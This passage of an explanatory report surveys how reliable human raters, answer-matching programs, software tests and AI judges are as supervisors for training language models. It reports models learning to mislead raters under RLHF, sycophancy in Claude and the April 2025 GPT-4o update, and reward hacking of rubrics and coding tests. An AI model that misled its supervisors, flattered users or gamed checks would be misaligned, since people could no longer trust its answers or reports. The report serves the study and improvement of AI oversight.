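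*AdvancedMathBench* (2026) relies on experts more directly. Its meta-verifier rewards the verifier for agreeing with an expert's judgement of the proof, and the system accepts a proof only if it passes all eight separate checks. The system reached an F1 of 82.1 on held-out proofs, well above OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

Systems that are called self-supervised or self-verifying can therefore depend on outside information in quite different ways:

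| System | What sets the reward | What comes from outside |
|---|---|---|
| Zuo and colleagues' majority voting | Agreement among the model's answers | No labels for the reward, but detecting collapse takes an answer key |
| Majority voting with Lean | Agreement and a formal proof | The proof checker |
| He and colleagues' Countdown test | The model's own verdicts | Earlier instruction training, in the more successful version |
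| DeepSeekMath-V2 | A trained verifier and meta-verifier | Expert scores for proofs and criticisms, until the last two rounds |
| *AdvancedMathBench* | A meta-verifier | Expert judgements of the proofs |

The starting model is a less visible source of outside information. DeepSeek's developers trained their verifier on worked examples of reasoning in mathematics and code before training it on expert scores. They don't say how many proofs and criticisms the experts scored, so other groups can't tell how much expert work they would need to repeat the result in another field.

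## How reliable are human supervisors?

DeepSeekMath-V2 learned to judge proofs by training on experts' scores, and most chatbots learn partly from people's ratings of their answers. Those ratings can be unreliable for several reasons. Suppose a company asks people to rate explanations of a rental contract. One rater may prefer a brief explanation and another a complete one, without either being mistaken. A rater may believe something false about tenancy law. Another may know the law but have only three minutes to check twenty pages. A rater may also accept a wrong explanation because it is well argued.

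Each problem needs a different remedy. Adding raters averages out individual mistakes, but it doesn't help if most raters share a false belief or find the same bad argument convincing. Extra time helps only if the rater knows what to look for. The company has to decide whether an explanation should be short or complete, because neither more raters nor more time will settle that.

### How often raters agree

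Raw agreement rates can be misleading. In *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically* (2026), two experts gave the same label 92.1% of the time, which was no better than chance. This can happen when nearly every item gets the same label. If two people each approve 96% of items at random, they agree on 92.3% of them (0.96² + 0.04²). Researchers therefore often report *Cohen's kappa*:

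kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. For those two experts it was −0.01. In 2022, the people who compared answers for OpenAI's InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, agreed with each other about 73% of the time. If chance agreement was 50%, their kappa was about 0.46. *Krippendorff's alpha* is a similar measure that works for any number of raters.

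Raters tend to agree more when they check for one specific fault. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), pairs of annotators agreed 88.9% of the time on whether a chatbot's response broke a stated rule, with a kappa of 0.76. Agreement varies on broader questions. In *Rating the Raters* (2026), human raters reached an alpha of 0.81 on how respectful a comment was, but only 0.55 on whether it was dehumanising.

Experts also disagree with each other. In *How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), two experts used the same written guide to classify what a chatbot did with a claim after a user disputed it, and their kappa was 0.54. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts rated 60 examples of emotional support from language models. Their kappa was 0.80 on how well the replies soothed the user, but only 0.40 on a quality called "endorse". The second figure is very uncertain because the sample was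 so small (95% confidence interval 0.04 to 0.64).

Crowd workers, whom researchers recruit online for short tasks, can be less reliable still. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026) compared labels from crowd workers and language models with those of human coders, using texts from 14 papers. The average alpha with the coders was 0.20 for crowd workers and 0.33 for language models. Crowd workers and coders found the same texts ambiguous, so ambiguity explains some of the disagreement, but not why the language models came closer to the coders on those texts.

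Raters can also agree with each other and be wrong. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) asked students to judge whether computer programs were correct. The students' verdicts correlated more strongly with each other (0.63) than with the programs' correctness (0.49).

### When approval rises and correctness does not

RLHF stands for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and Wen and colleagues wanted to know whether it makes a model's mistakes harder for people to notice. They used two tasks:

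- **Reading.** The model read a question about a long passage, chose between two answers and argued for its choice. The 35 raters, mostly teachers, writers, editors and students, had three minutes to decide which answer was right. The passages average about 5,000 tokens, which most people would need around fifteen minutes to read.
- **Programming.** The model wrote a program, and ten students with Python experience had ten minutes to decide whether it was correct. They could run it and write their own tests.

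Raters judged the model's answers to 250 questions per task, from before and after reinforcement learning, without knowing which version had produced each answer. They earned more for accurate verdicts, $3 instead of $1.50 for a question and up to $9 for a program.

Collecting human verdicts during training would have cost too much, so the researchers used substitutes. For the reading task, they tried two reward models. One was trained on people's judgements of similar arguments, and the other on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare chatbots' answers. For the programming task, they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest tests, because raters in a pilot study had written only two or three simple tests per program.

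Correctness barely changed in any of the three experiments, but approval rose in all of them. The false positive rates below cover only problems that both versions of the model got wrong.

| Source of the reward | Change in approval | Raters' error rate, before and after | False positive rate, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judgements of similar arguments | +6.0 points | 42.9%, 58.5% | 41.0%, 65.1% |
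| Chatbot Arena votes | +9.4 points | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Two easy programming tests | +14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the first experiment, the raters ended up doing worse than chance. They had not become careless, since they used the full three minutes for both versions of the reading model and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs than on the earlier ones.

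Before training, the model's arguments for wrong answers often contradicted themselves or cited irrelevant evidence. After training, they were more consistent and sometimes included invented statistics. The wrong programs became harder to read, and some passed all three to five tests that a rater wrote, while earlier ones typically failed the first. One of these programs passed only 26.8% of the problem's full tests, while the program the model wrote for the same problem before training had passed 58.3%.

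When Wen and colleagues rewarded true correctness instead, the model became more accurate, and people missed its remaining mistakes much less often. This suggests that the flawed rewards caused the problem, rather than reinforcement learning itself.

### The dispute over the experiment

Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code and challenged this result in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* They found that the reading model received only the first few hundred tokens of each passage during training, which was not enough to answer the question in 86–88% of cases. The reward models received none of the passage. Under these conditions, a model can learn to argue persuasively but not to choose the right answer. When they repeated the training, their model chose the same answer letter about 98% of the time.

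They then corrected the experiment that used Chatbot Arena votes. They switched to Llama 3.1, which can read longer texts, and gave the full passage to both the model and the reward model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. When they kept Llama 3.1 but reintroduced the problem of missing text, accuracy stayed close to chance, though the reward no longer rose at the expense of accuracy. They did not correct the other two experiments or repeat the human study, so they didn't test whether people would still fall for the remaining mistakes.

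*Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*, a version of the critique on the forum LessWrong, includes a reply from the original researchers. They point out that popular training software commonly cuts long texts short, and say they withheld the passage from the reward model on purpose, to imitate people who have no time to check a long document. The critics respond that the original paper mentioned neither choice. The critics also found a milder form of the issue in programming, where about 30% of the problem descriptions were cut short, but they would be somewhat surprised if this explained most of the effect there.

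The human results still show that people accept more wrong answers from a model trained on a reward that can't reflect whether its answers are correct. Supervisors face this situation when they have no time to check the evidence. But we can learn little from the reading experiments about what happens when the model and its supervisor can both see the evidence. The only corrected run suggests that the model then learns to give correct answers.

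### Why feedback can reward agreement

People may also rate an answer highly because it agrees with the user. A model trained on such ratings can become *sycophantic*, meaning it agrees with or flatters users at the expense of accuracy. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong et al., 2023) found sycophancy in all five assistants tested. When a user replied "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?", Anthropic's Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted to a mistake on 98% of questions.

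"Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models" tested whether human feedback contributes to models' tendency to agree with users. It analysed 15,000 comparisons from HH-RLHF, Anthropic's set of human preferences for training assistants. GPT-4 described how the two answers in each pair differed on 23 features, and a statistical model estimated how much each feature affected people's choices. Agreement with the user's views was consistently among the strongest predictors. Truthfulness also made an answer more likely to be chosen, and no single feature changed the probability by more than about six percentage points.

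Sharma and colleagues also showed crowd workers two replies to each of 266 common misconceptions. One reply corrected the user and explained why. The other agreed with the user, and was unusually persuasive because the researchers had used a reward model to pick it from 4,096 attempts. The five people who judged each pair usually preferred the correction, but did so less often when the misconception was harder to recognise as false. These raters didn't hold the beliefs themselves, so a wish to be flattered can't explain their choices. They couldn't look anything up, which made it hard to resist a persuasive falsehood.

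More recent evidence suggests that the preference for agreement is fairly weak. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) studied three datasets of human comparisons and separated agreement with valid claims from agreement with invalid ones. When one answer was more agreeable than the other, people preferred it about 59% of the time in HH-RLHF and Chatbot Arena, and 52% of the time in Community Alignment, a dataset collected across five countries to study differences in values.

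Much of this preference was for agreeing with users who were right. But when a user made an invalid moral or interpersonal claim, Chatbot Arena voters still chose the more agreeable answer 23.4 percentage points more often than the less agreeable one. Community Alignment annotators slightly favoured the less agreeable answer for the same kind of claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues add that a model trained on data full of valid claims might still learn to agree with users who are wrong, since agreement would usually be rewarded.

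Sycophancy has causes other than feedback. Sharma and colleagues found that it was already present in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began. Bhattacharjee and colleagues increased inappropriate agreement by about seven percentage points across 14 models just by placing a profile of the user before the question.

### The GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to the GPT-4o model in ChatGPT and began withdrawing it within days. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed this behaviour to too much focus on short-term feedback.

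OpenAI published a fuller account on 2 May, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). It describes several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that together these changes weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It also says that user ratings can favour agreeable answers and probably amplified the shift towards sycophancy. This was an early assessment, and the post reports no experiment that isolates the effect of the ratings.

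User approval also influenced the decision to release the update. OpenAI had tried it on a small number of users and looked at their ratings, their choices between answers and how much they used the model. The results were good, as were those of the company's automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because users seemed to like it, and later called this the wrong decision. A test based on approval was unlikely to catch sycophancy, because the training had partly optimised the model for approval.

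### Models that point out faults

A list of possible faults to check can help raters. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a version of GPT-4, called CriticGPT, to write such lists for code. They paid contractors to insert subtle bugs into programs written by ChatGPT and describe each bug. The contractors then ranked several critiques of each altered program. Because they knew where the bug was, they could easily tell whether a critique had found it. Raters agreed less about critiques of unaltered programs, and critics trained only on those programs performed much worse.

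CriticGPT found many more of the bugs that contractors had inserted than other contractors did, even though these reviewers typically had five years of Python experience and spent about 50 minutes on each review. McAleese and colleagues attribute this mainly to the reviewers' shorter lists of comments, then to gaps in their knowledge, such as unfamiliar software libraries, and to the difficulty of some bugs. For naturally occurring mistakes, raters preferred the model's critique to a person's in 63% of cases.

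CriticGPT also invented bugs and raised trivial objections much more often than people did. Its longer critiques found more real bugs but also contained more false ones. Some contractors started from CriticGPT's critique and could delete comments or add their own. Their critiques were about as thorough as the model's and much more thorough than those of unaided contractors. They contained fewer invented bugs than the model's critiques but more than those of people working alone, so the contractors evidently didn't remove every bug the model had invented.

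The researchers also applied CriticGPT to ChatGPT training answers that a first rater had called flawless. When CriticGPT reported a problem, a second rater who saw the critique substantially lowered the answer's rating in 24% of cases. Without critiques, second raters gave similarly poor ratings to only 6% of "flawless" answers. The difference is partly due to selection, since the 24% covers only answers in which CriticGPT reported a problem. Some raters may also have believed false objections, because these answers had no known bugs to check the critiques against.

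The method required months of data collection, and each critique in the main tests took 28 samples from the model. McAleese and colleagues did not test whether the improved ratings train a better chatbot, because that experiment would have been too expensive. Later models seem to be better critics, at least in mathematics. In Huang and colleagues' study of proof checking, GPT-5-mini found errors that human graders had missed. But most of a smaller model's objections to supposedly correct proofs were baseless, so a weak critic could waste more of a rater's time than it saves.

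### Experts, more time and more raters

Expert raters help most on questions that have a definite answer. In *What Users Cannot See*, the experts' agreement with each other on "soothing" had a kappa of 0.80, while agreement between the average lay rating and the average expert rating had a kappa of 0.53. On "endorse", the two figures were 0.40 and 0.41, so paying for experts would not have given a more consistent standard. Experience didn't keep Wen and colleagues' programmers from making mistakes either, though they were paid up to three times as much per verdict as the readers.

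More time should help raters who haven't been able to read the evidence. Groups of three to five people, working without a time limit, produced the answer key for Wen and colleagues' reading task. But Wen and colleagues didn't vary the time limit for their own raters, so their study doesn't show how much more time would have reduced errors. McAleese and colleagues' contractors still missed many bugs in 50-minute reviews, five times as long as Wen and colleagues allowed for a program.

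Averaging several raters' scores cancels out some of their individual differences. In *Generative AI for Managerial Decision-Making under Ambiguity and Sycophancy* (2026), a language model's scores correlated better with the average of 16 experts' scores than the experts' scores did with each other. This doesn't show that the model is a better judge than an expert, because an average is less noisy than one person's rating and therefore easier to correlate with.

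As with repeated verdicts from an AI judge, majority voting increases errors when most of the verdicts are wrong. Suppose five raters independently judge each wrong answer, with the error rates from Wen and colleagues' first experiment, and all wrong answers are equally convincing. Before training, one rater accepts 41% of wrong answers and a majority of five accepts 33%. After training, one rater accepts 65% and the majority accepts 77%. Five verdicts would cost between $7.50 and $15 per question at the study's rates. Requiring all five raters to accept an answer would cut false positives after training to 12%, but it would also throw out every correct answer that even one rater rejected.

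## How reliable are automatic checkers and AI judges?

Programs and AI judges don't run short of time as human raters do, but they also make mistakes. Programs that compare an answer with a key err mostly by rejecting correct answers, while software tests err mostly by accepting wrong programs. AI judges are more often too lenient than too strict. Gupta and Joshi, who surveyed 58 studies, conclude that whether a checker is too lenient or too strict depends less on its type than on what it actually tests and who built it.

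### Programs that match answers to a key

A matching program extracts the final answer from a response, converts it to a standard form and compares it with the key. In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) tested three popular programs on a strong open reasoning model's answers to questions from four mathematics training sets and one general science set. They used GPT-4o to decide which answers were equivalent to the key, and its decisions on 1,000 examples agreed closely with those of two human annotators (kappa 0.93). The table shows the share of correct answers that each program accepted.

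| Program | MATH | DeepscaleR | ORZ-Math | Skywork-OR1 | General science |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Verl | 92% | 86% | 89% | 78% | 35% |
| Qwen-Math | 95% | 94% | 94% | 86% | 58% |
| Hugging Face | 95% | 94% | 95% | 88% | 47% |

On the four mathematics sets, these shares average 86% to 93%. Verl's program does worst because it mainly compares strings of characters, while the other two can interpret mathematical notation. Those two can still miss an equivalence that depends on the question. In one geometry problem, a program marked the model's answer of 45° wrong because the answer key gave the angle as π/4.

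The programs' precision was at least 99% in mathematics and 98% in general science, so nearly all the answers they accepted were correct. But they may have accepted more than 1% of the wrong answers. For example, if 80% of answers are correct and a program accepts 93% of those, then at 99% precision it also accepts almost 4% of the wrong ones.

False negative figures are also easy to misread. *TinyV*, an audit that Gupta and Joshi describe, examined 226,000 answers that a matching program had rejected and found that 38.5% were correct. Most of these differed from the answer key in language, formatting or notation. That figure is the share of *rejections* that were mistaken. The false negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that are rejected, can be much lower when most of the generator's answers are correct.

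In *Where the Verifier Fails*, Xin (2026) tested matching programs without needing anyone to decide which answers were correct. Xin rewrote the reference answer in ways that can't change its meaning, so any rejection is a false negative, and in ways that do change it, so any acceptance is a false positive. Gupta and Joshi report that four configurations of common programs accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same equivalent rewrites. Two configurations of a single library disagreed on half of them. Another setup accepted answers that were off by one whenever the correct answer was 10,000 or more, perhaps because it allowed a small percentage error. These percentages don't predict error rates in use, because real generators don't write answers in the same proportions as the rewrites. But the differences between configurations mean that "we checked answers with a standard library" is not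 enough information to reproduce a result.

### Software tests and formal proofs

A matching program compares an answer with one reference answer, but a test suite can try code on only some of its possible inputs. Stroebl and colleagues' example program, which turned decimals into whole numbers, passed because no test contained a decimal. Gupta and Joshi cite an earlier study that expanded HumanEval's tests 80-fold, which lowered models' measured pass@k by as much as 29%.

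Adding tests can catch more wrong programs, but it can also cause correct ones to be rejected. In a study of MBPP, the original tests accepted 15.3% of a base model's programs that extended tests rejected. But on inspection, only about half of such programs were wrong, so the extended tests had faults too. Rajan's *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* found a similar trade-off. For 28.5% of the SWE-bench Verified tasks sampled, an automated attacker found a repair that was known to be wrong but still passed the tests. When a language model wrote additional tests to close such gaps, 61.9% of those tests were defective and rejected the reference repair.

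Formal proof checkers are much stricter, but they have a related weakness. Lean can certify that a proof establishes a formal statement, but it can't check whether the statement expresses the problem its author had in mind. One audit of five Lean benchmarks reported 4,833 possible defects and proved 398 of them mechanically. Some statements were trivially true, which makes a prover look better than it is, and others were impossible to prove.

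### Faulty answer keys and the SWE-bench audits

Gupta and Joshi collect several estimates of how often reference answers are wrong. About 11% of HumanEval's reference solutions have errors, as do about 20% of the step labels in PRM800K, which Lightman and colleagues collected. In a sample of tasks that ask for a database query, 62% had annotation errors. In another case, researchers set out to collect only a model's wrong answers, but 16.4% of the answers they collected were right.

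The most thorough audits concern SWE-bench, which tests whether a model can fix real bugs in open-source software. Each task gives the model a bug report and the code from before the bug was fixed. Hidden tests then check whether the model's fix works. In 2024, OpenAI released SWE-bench Verified, a smaller version with 500 tasks selected from 1,699 that software engineers had screened, with three reviewing each task.

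OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes what this screening missed. The company selected the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not consistently solved in 64 attempts, and at least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious faults in 82 of them, or 59.4%:

- In 49 tasks, the tests demanded details of the original repair that the model had no reason to reproduce. One test file imported a function called `get_annotation`, a name that appeared nowhere in the problem report, so working repairs failed before the tests could run.
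- In 26 tasks, the tests covered extra features. One task described a single fault in a mathematical function, but its tests came from a change that had fixed three.
- The other 7 had miscellaneous faults.

The audit covered only tasks that a strong model often failed, so 59.4% is not the error rate for the whole benchmark. The 82 tasks make up 16% of the benchmark. If no model could solve them from the description alone, the highest possible score would be 83.6%. The best reported score was already 80.9%. Auditing often-failed tasks is also a good way to find tests that reject correct repairs, but tests that accept wrong ones, such as those Rajan found, would more often be on tasks that models appear to solve.

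OpenAI also found that models had seen some of the tasks during training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one, the tests required a parameter that the task description didn't clearly mention, and the model's reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced it. So tests that require details of the original fix can fail a model that solves the stated problem and pass one that remembers the published fix.

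OpenAI at first recommended SWE-Bench Pro, a harder benchmark from Scale AI, as a replacement. It withdrew that recommendation after a second audit, described in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks as possibly faulty. AI agents then investigated each flagged task several times, and a researcher made the final decision. This process found 200 broken tasks (27.4% of the benchmark). Five engineers also reviewed each flagged task and judged 249 broken (34.1%). Neither group examined the other 445 tasks closely, so the true figure could be higher.

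*SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, a separate audit of the whole set, found that 15–24% of tasks were unsolvable. OpenAI's figures are higher partly because it also counted tasks whose tests were so incomplete that a partial repair could pass. Without the tasks where this was the main fault, its figures fall to about 23% and 25%, closer to the audit's range.

The best models nevertheless passed 80.3% of SWE-Bench Pro. If 30% of its tasks are broken, they must have passed at least a third of the broken ones. Incomplete tests can explain some of these passes. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* mentions another explanation, that some models had copied solutions from the projects' recorded history.

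Scale Labs, the research arm of the company behind the benchmark, released a revised version in September 2026. Ganhotra (2026) proposes in *Stop Over-Trusting AI Coding Leaderboards* that every leaderboard publish its audit results, the hidden requirements in its tests, its checks for leaked solutions and a separate score on any cleaner subset. The separate score would show readers how much a model's lead depends on disputed tasks. Faults in such tests also matter when developers use them to reward a generator, though few training environments get as much scrutiny as a famous benchmark.

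### AI judges

An AI judge can recognise that π/4 and 45° are the same angle, but this flexibility usually comes with more false positives. Gupta and Joshi report these error rates:

| Checker | Test answers | Wrong answers accepted | Correct answers rejected | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching program | MATH-500 | 0% | 10.4% | 0.90 |
| Language model as verifier | MATH-500 | 33.6% | 16.2% | 0.50 |
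| AceMath-7B-RM, a trained reward model | Sets with artificially corrupted wrong answers | 2.0% | 39.2% | 0.59 |

The first two rows come from *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). The language model did worse than the matching program on both measures, although the matching program would have done worse on a set with less tidy answers than MATH-500. The eight judges that Iyengar tested on MATH-500 were even more lenient, accepting about half of the wrong answers.

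AceMath-7B-RM is the exception, since it rejected many correct answers and accepted few wrong ones. This may be partly because of where the researchers set the passing score, since a lower one would have accepted more correct answers and more wrong ones. The wrong answers may also have been unusually easy to spot, because the researchers made them by corrupting text instead of collecting a generator's real mistakes.

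Using a program and a judge together can work better than either alone. Huang and colleagues had a matching program check each answer first, then sent only the answers it rejected to a small trained verifier, which compared them with the answer key. On Skywork-OR1, this raised the share of correct answers accepted from 87.7% to 97.6%, while precision fell only from 98.8% to 98.0%. However, they found that a verifier's accuracy on a fixed set of answers is a poor predictor of how well it holds up when a model is being trained to produce answers it accepts.

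### Why nine judges can count as two

A panel of judges from different companies can correct a single judge's mistakes, but this works well only if the judges make different mistakes. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) tested this with nine models from seven companies on three datasets of 1,000 items each. In two of the datasets, the judges decided whether the second sentence in a pair follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. In the third, they chose the more likely of two explanations. The correct answer was the majority view of 100 human annotators.

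Kohli recorded which items each judge got wrong and calculated the correlation between every pair of judges. A standard formula from survey statistics then gives the effective number of votes:

effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × φ)

Here k is the number of judges and φ is the average correlation between their errors. Nine judges count as nine independent votes if φ is 0 and as one vote if φ is 1. On the first dataset φ was 0.391, so the nine judges counted as 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent votes. Averaging their verdicts is about as noisy as averaging two independent ones. Adding more judges of the same kind could not raise the number of independent votes above 1/φ, or about 2.6.

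| Dataset | Effective votes | Accuracy of the panel | Accuracy of the best judge | Expected accuracy with independent votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI | 2.18 | 72.0% | 71.8% | 94% |
| SNLI | 2.35 | 77.7% | 84.2% | 92% |
| AlphaNLI | 2.48 | 88.7% | 91.2% | 96% |

Even on the 319 MNLI items where all nine judges gave the same answer, they were wrong 29 times. Independent judges with the same individual accuracy would almost never all have given the same wrong answer. Methods that give better judges more weight recovered at most 11% of the lost accuracy.

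Two features of the study make the panel look somewhat worse than it would in practice. Kohli identified the best judge after seeing all the results, which a developer without labelled data can't do. And people disagreed strongly on a third of the items, so some of the shared "errors" may be reasonable readings that most annotators didn't choose. This disagreement can't fully explain the shared errors, because Kohli found only 2.0 effective votes on RewardBench, a benchmark where the judge picks the better of two answers.

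The choice of judges matters more than their number. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) also used RewardBench and found an average error correlation of 0.42 between leading models from different companies, about the same as between different versions of Google's Gemini (0.40). The correlation was only 0.07 between a leading model and an open-weight model. By Kohli's formula, two leading judges count as 1.4 independent votes and a mixed pair as 1.9. But the open-weight models were less accurate, and an independent vote helps little if it is often wrong. The study doesn't establish why the leading models share so many errors.

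### Why a verifier gets worse as its generator improves

A weak generator's mistakes are often obvious, such as a step that contradicts the one before it. A strong generator makes fewer obvious mistakes, so its remaining errors are harder to find. *Variation in Verification*, cited by Gupta and Joshi, measured this effect with judges that had no answer key. As the generator got stronger, the share of wrong answers that a judge rejected fell from 68% to 17%.

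If the judge accepted 90% of correct answers in both cases (an invented figure), J would fall from 0.58 to 0.07. The judge's verdicts would then carry almost no information about whether the stronger generator's answers were correct.

Judges also reject correct answers more often when problems are harder. In the same study, they rejected 49.0% of correct answers to the hardest quarter of problems and 0.6% of those to the easiest quarter. Judges are therefore least reliable on the problems where a strong generator can still improve.

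Having an answer key reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Huang and colleagues found that the Hugging Face program accepted an average of 92% of correct answers from models that reason at length, a smaller share than it accepted from weaker models. They attribute this to difficult problems that only the stronger models can solve, because the answers to those problems are harder to match to the key. These studies compare different generators, and few researchers have followed a verifier's error rates on a single generator as that generator trains.

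### Scoring answers with a rubric

Many useful tasks have no answer key. Suppose someone who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks whether they can use ibuprofen for a headache. A *rubric* lists what a good answer should contain, and an AI judge decides whether the answer meets each criterion:

- Warns that the combination increases the risk of bleeding (5 points)
- Advises checking with a doctor or pharmacist (3 points)
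- Suggests asking about a safer painkiller (2 points)

An answer that meets the first two criteria scores 8 out of 10, or 0.8. Splitting the judgement into criteria makes each decision easier, but the score can be wrong for two reasons.

The judge may misapply the rubric, for example by giving 5 points to an answer that mentions only an upset stomach. Gupta and Joshi cite *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), in which Mahmoud and colleagues compared a weak judge's decisions with those of a panel of leading models. On medical rubrics, the judge wrongly credited 10.3% of unmet criteria and rejected 6.8% of those the answer had met. On science rubrics, the figures were 19.8% and 4.4%. The true rates could differ, because leading models share many errors and a panel of them is not an independent standard. Stronger judges also struggle with close calls. On the harder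 half of disputed criteria in the *RubricEval* benchmark, 18 judges were right between 56% and 85% of the time, where guessing would give 50%.

The second possible fault is in the rubric itself. Unlike the first, it can't be fixed by using a better judge. The three criteria above don't penalise advice to double the warfarin, so even a perfect judge would give full marks to an answer that meets all three and includes that advice.

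Mahmoud and colleagues' training runs illustrate the difference. With the weak medical judge, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers didn't meet rose from 39% to 65% during training. With a strong judge, it did not rise. But when other AI judges compared whole answers without the rubric, they preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. The trained model had apparently learned to satisfy the rubric at the expense of qualities the rubric left out. This evidence is limited because the preferences came from AI judges and some of the results rest on a single training run.

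A rubric or answer key can also leave out how the system reached its conclusion. Scale Labs' CliniCARE-Bench tested 16 AI systems on 750 real patient cases. Up to one in five of a system's correct verdicts rested on an investigation that the case writers had explicitly prohibited. A checker that looked only at the verdict would have given full credit in those cases.

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal and colleagues found that models scored higher when trained on rubrics written with a reference answer at hand. These models scored 35.9 on HealthBench, a set of medical conversations, while models trained on rubrics written without one scored 32.0. An expert's reference answer probably helps the rubric's writer include points that are easy to forget.

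### Rewarding the probability of a reference text

When a reference answer is too long or loosely worded for a program to match, developers can train the generator without a separate verifier. The generator reasons about the question, and the training software then calculates the probability the generator assigns to the reference answer after that reasoning. Reasoning that makes the reference answer more probable earns a higher reward.

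Gupta and Joshi describe one such method, VeriFree, which uses the probability of the whole reference answer as the reward. If a question has only one correct answer and the generator would write it 40% of the time after its reasoning, the reward is 0.4. Checking a sampled answer for an exact match would give a reward of 1 for 40% of answers and 0 for the rest. Both methods give the same average reward, but VeriFree's has less random variation.

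Like exact matching, the method also fails to reward correct answers that are written differently from the reference. Suppose the reference is "1/2", and the generator writes that 40% of the time and "0.5" 50% of the time. It is right 90% of the time, but its reward is only 0.4. VeriFree reports that adding equivalent answers helped only slightly.

Long references cause another difficulty, because the probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities. If every token in a 20-token answer has a probability of 0.9, the whole answer has a probability of only 0.12. A method called RLPR uses the average token probability instead, which is 0.9 in this example. On general questions, its rewards separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of about 0.90 against human labels, compared with 0.69 for a model verifier and 0.61 for a matching program. Correct paraphrases still tend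 to get rewards that are too low. Both methods avoid verifier errors, but they still depend on a correct reference text.

### How to measure a verifier

A verifier's error rates depend on the generator it judges, so Gupta and Joshi recommend measuring both rates on that generator's outputs at the start and end of training.

Experts can check a sample of answers instead of all of them. Suppose a verifier accepts 700 of a generator's 1,000 answers and rejects 300, and experts examine 100 from each group.

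| | Answers | Correct among the 100 checked | Estimated correct | Estimated wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 700 | 90 | 630 | 70 |
| Rejected | 300 | 20 | 60 | 240 |

The false positive rate is 70 / 310, or 23%, and the false negative rate is 60 / 690, or 9%, so J is about 0.69. These estimates are rough. Finding 10 errors among 100 accepted answers is consistent with a true error share of about 5% to 18% in that group, and that uncertainty alone would put the false positive rate between 12% and 34%. A developer who needs to know whether a rate is 2% or 5% has to check many more answers, or focus the checking on the group where errors matter most.

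A random sample will also miss rare faults that a generator might later find. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) recommends *fuzzing* the verifier before training, which means feeding it many altered or malformed answers to find wrong ones that it accepts. It also recommends running a strict and a permissive version of the verifier and inspecting the answers on which they disagree, since those cases are the most likely to contain an error.

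Gupta and Joshi also recommend reporting details that papers often omit, such as the verifier's version, its configuration and how it extracts answers. They want researchers to name the grader that produced the final test scores separately from the verifier that supplied the reward. If the same program does both jobs, any wrong answers it accepts during training will also count as correct in the results.

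## How much supervisor error can training tolerate?

A supervisor that makes many mistakes can still train a generator, as long as correct answers receive higher rewards on average than wrong ones. How much the mistakes harm training depends on how frequent they are and whether they are random or repeatedly favour the same wrong answers.

### Why random errors weaken the signal

Suppose a supervisor's errors depend only on whether an answer is correct, not on the question or the wording. If the true reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, then

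expected reward = false positive rate + J × true reward

With 10% false positives and 30% false negatives, J is 0.6. Wrong answers earn 0.1 on average and correct ones earn 0.7.

Reinforcement learning compares each reward with the group average. That average also includes the false positive rate, so subtracting it leaves

expected advantage = J × (true reward − average true reward)

If half the answers in a group are correct, a perfect supervisor gives correct answers +0.5 and wrong ones −0.5. This supervisor gives them +0.3 and −0.3 on average. The generator still moves in the right direction, but the average signal is 60% as strong.

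When J is zero, correct and wrong answers receive the same reward on average. Individual rewards still change the generator, but in no consistent direction. J is negative when the supervisor accepts wrong answers more often than correct ones, for example 60% of wrong answers and only 50% of correct ones. Wrong answers then receive more reward on average, so training makes them more common.

GRPO also divides by the standard deviation of the rewards, which makes the loss of signal depend on how hard the problem is. *Rate or Fate?* (Rad, Filom and colleagues, 2026) derives a formula for this effect in large groups. By this formula, the supervisor with a J of 0.6 keeps 61% of the usual signal on a problem that the generator solves half the time. On a problem that it solves once in 100 attempts, only 19% remains, because the rare correct answer no longer stands out among the false positives.

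### Training with randomly flipped verdicts

Rad and colleagues tested the theory by training Qwen2.5-3B to write Python programs. They judged each program by running tests, then randomly changed some of the verdicts. Each training run went through 10,239 problems twice, and each score below is an average of five runs. The untrained model solved 12.8% of the held-out problems.

| False positive rate | False negative rate | J | Problems solved after training |
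|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0% | 1.0 | 20.8% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.7 | 18.6% |
| 0% | 70% | 0.3 | 16.0% |
| 70% | 0% | 0.3 | 14.6% |
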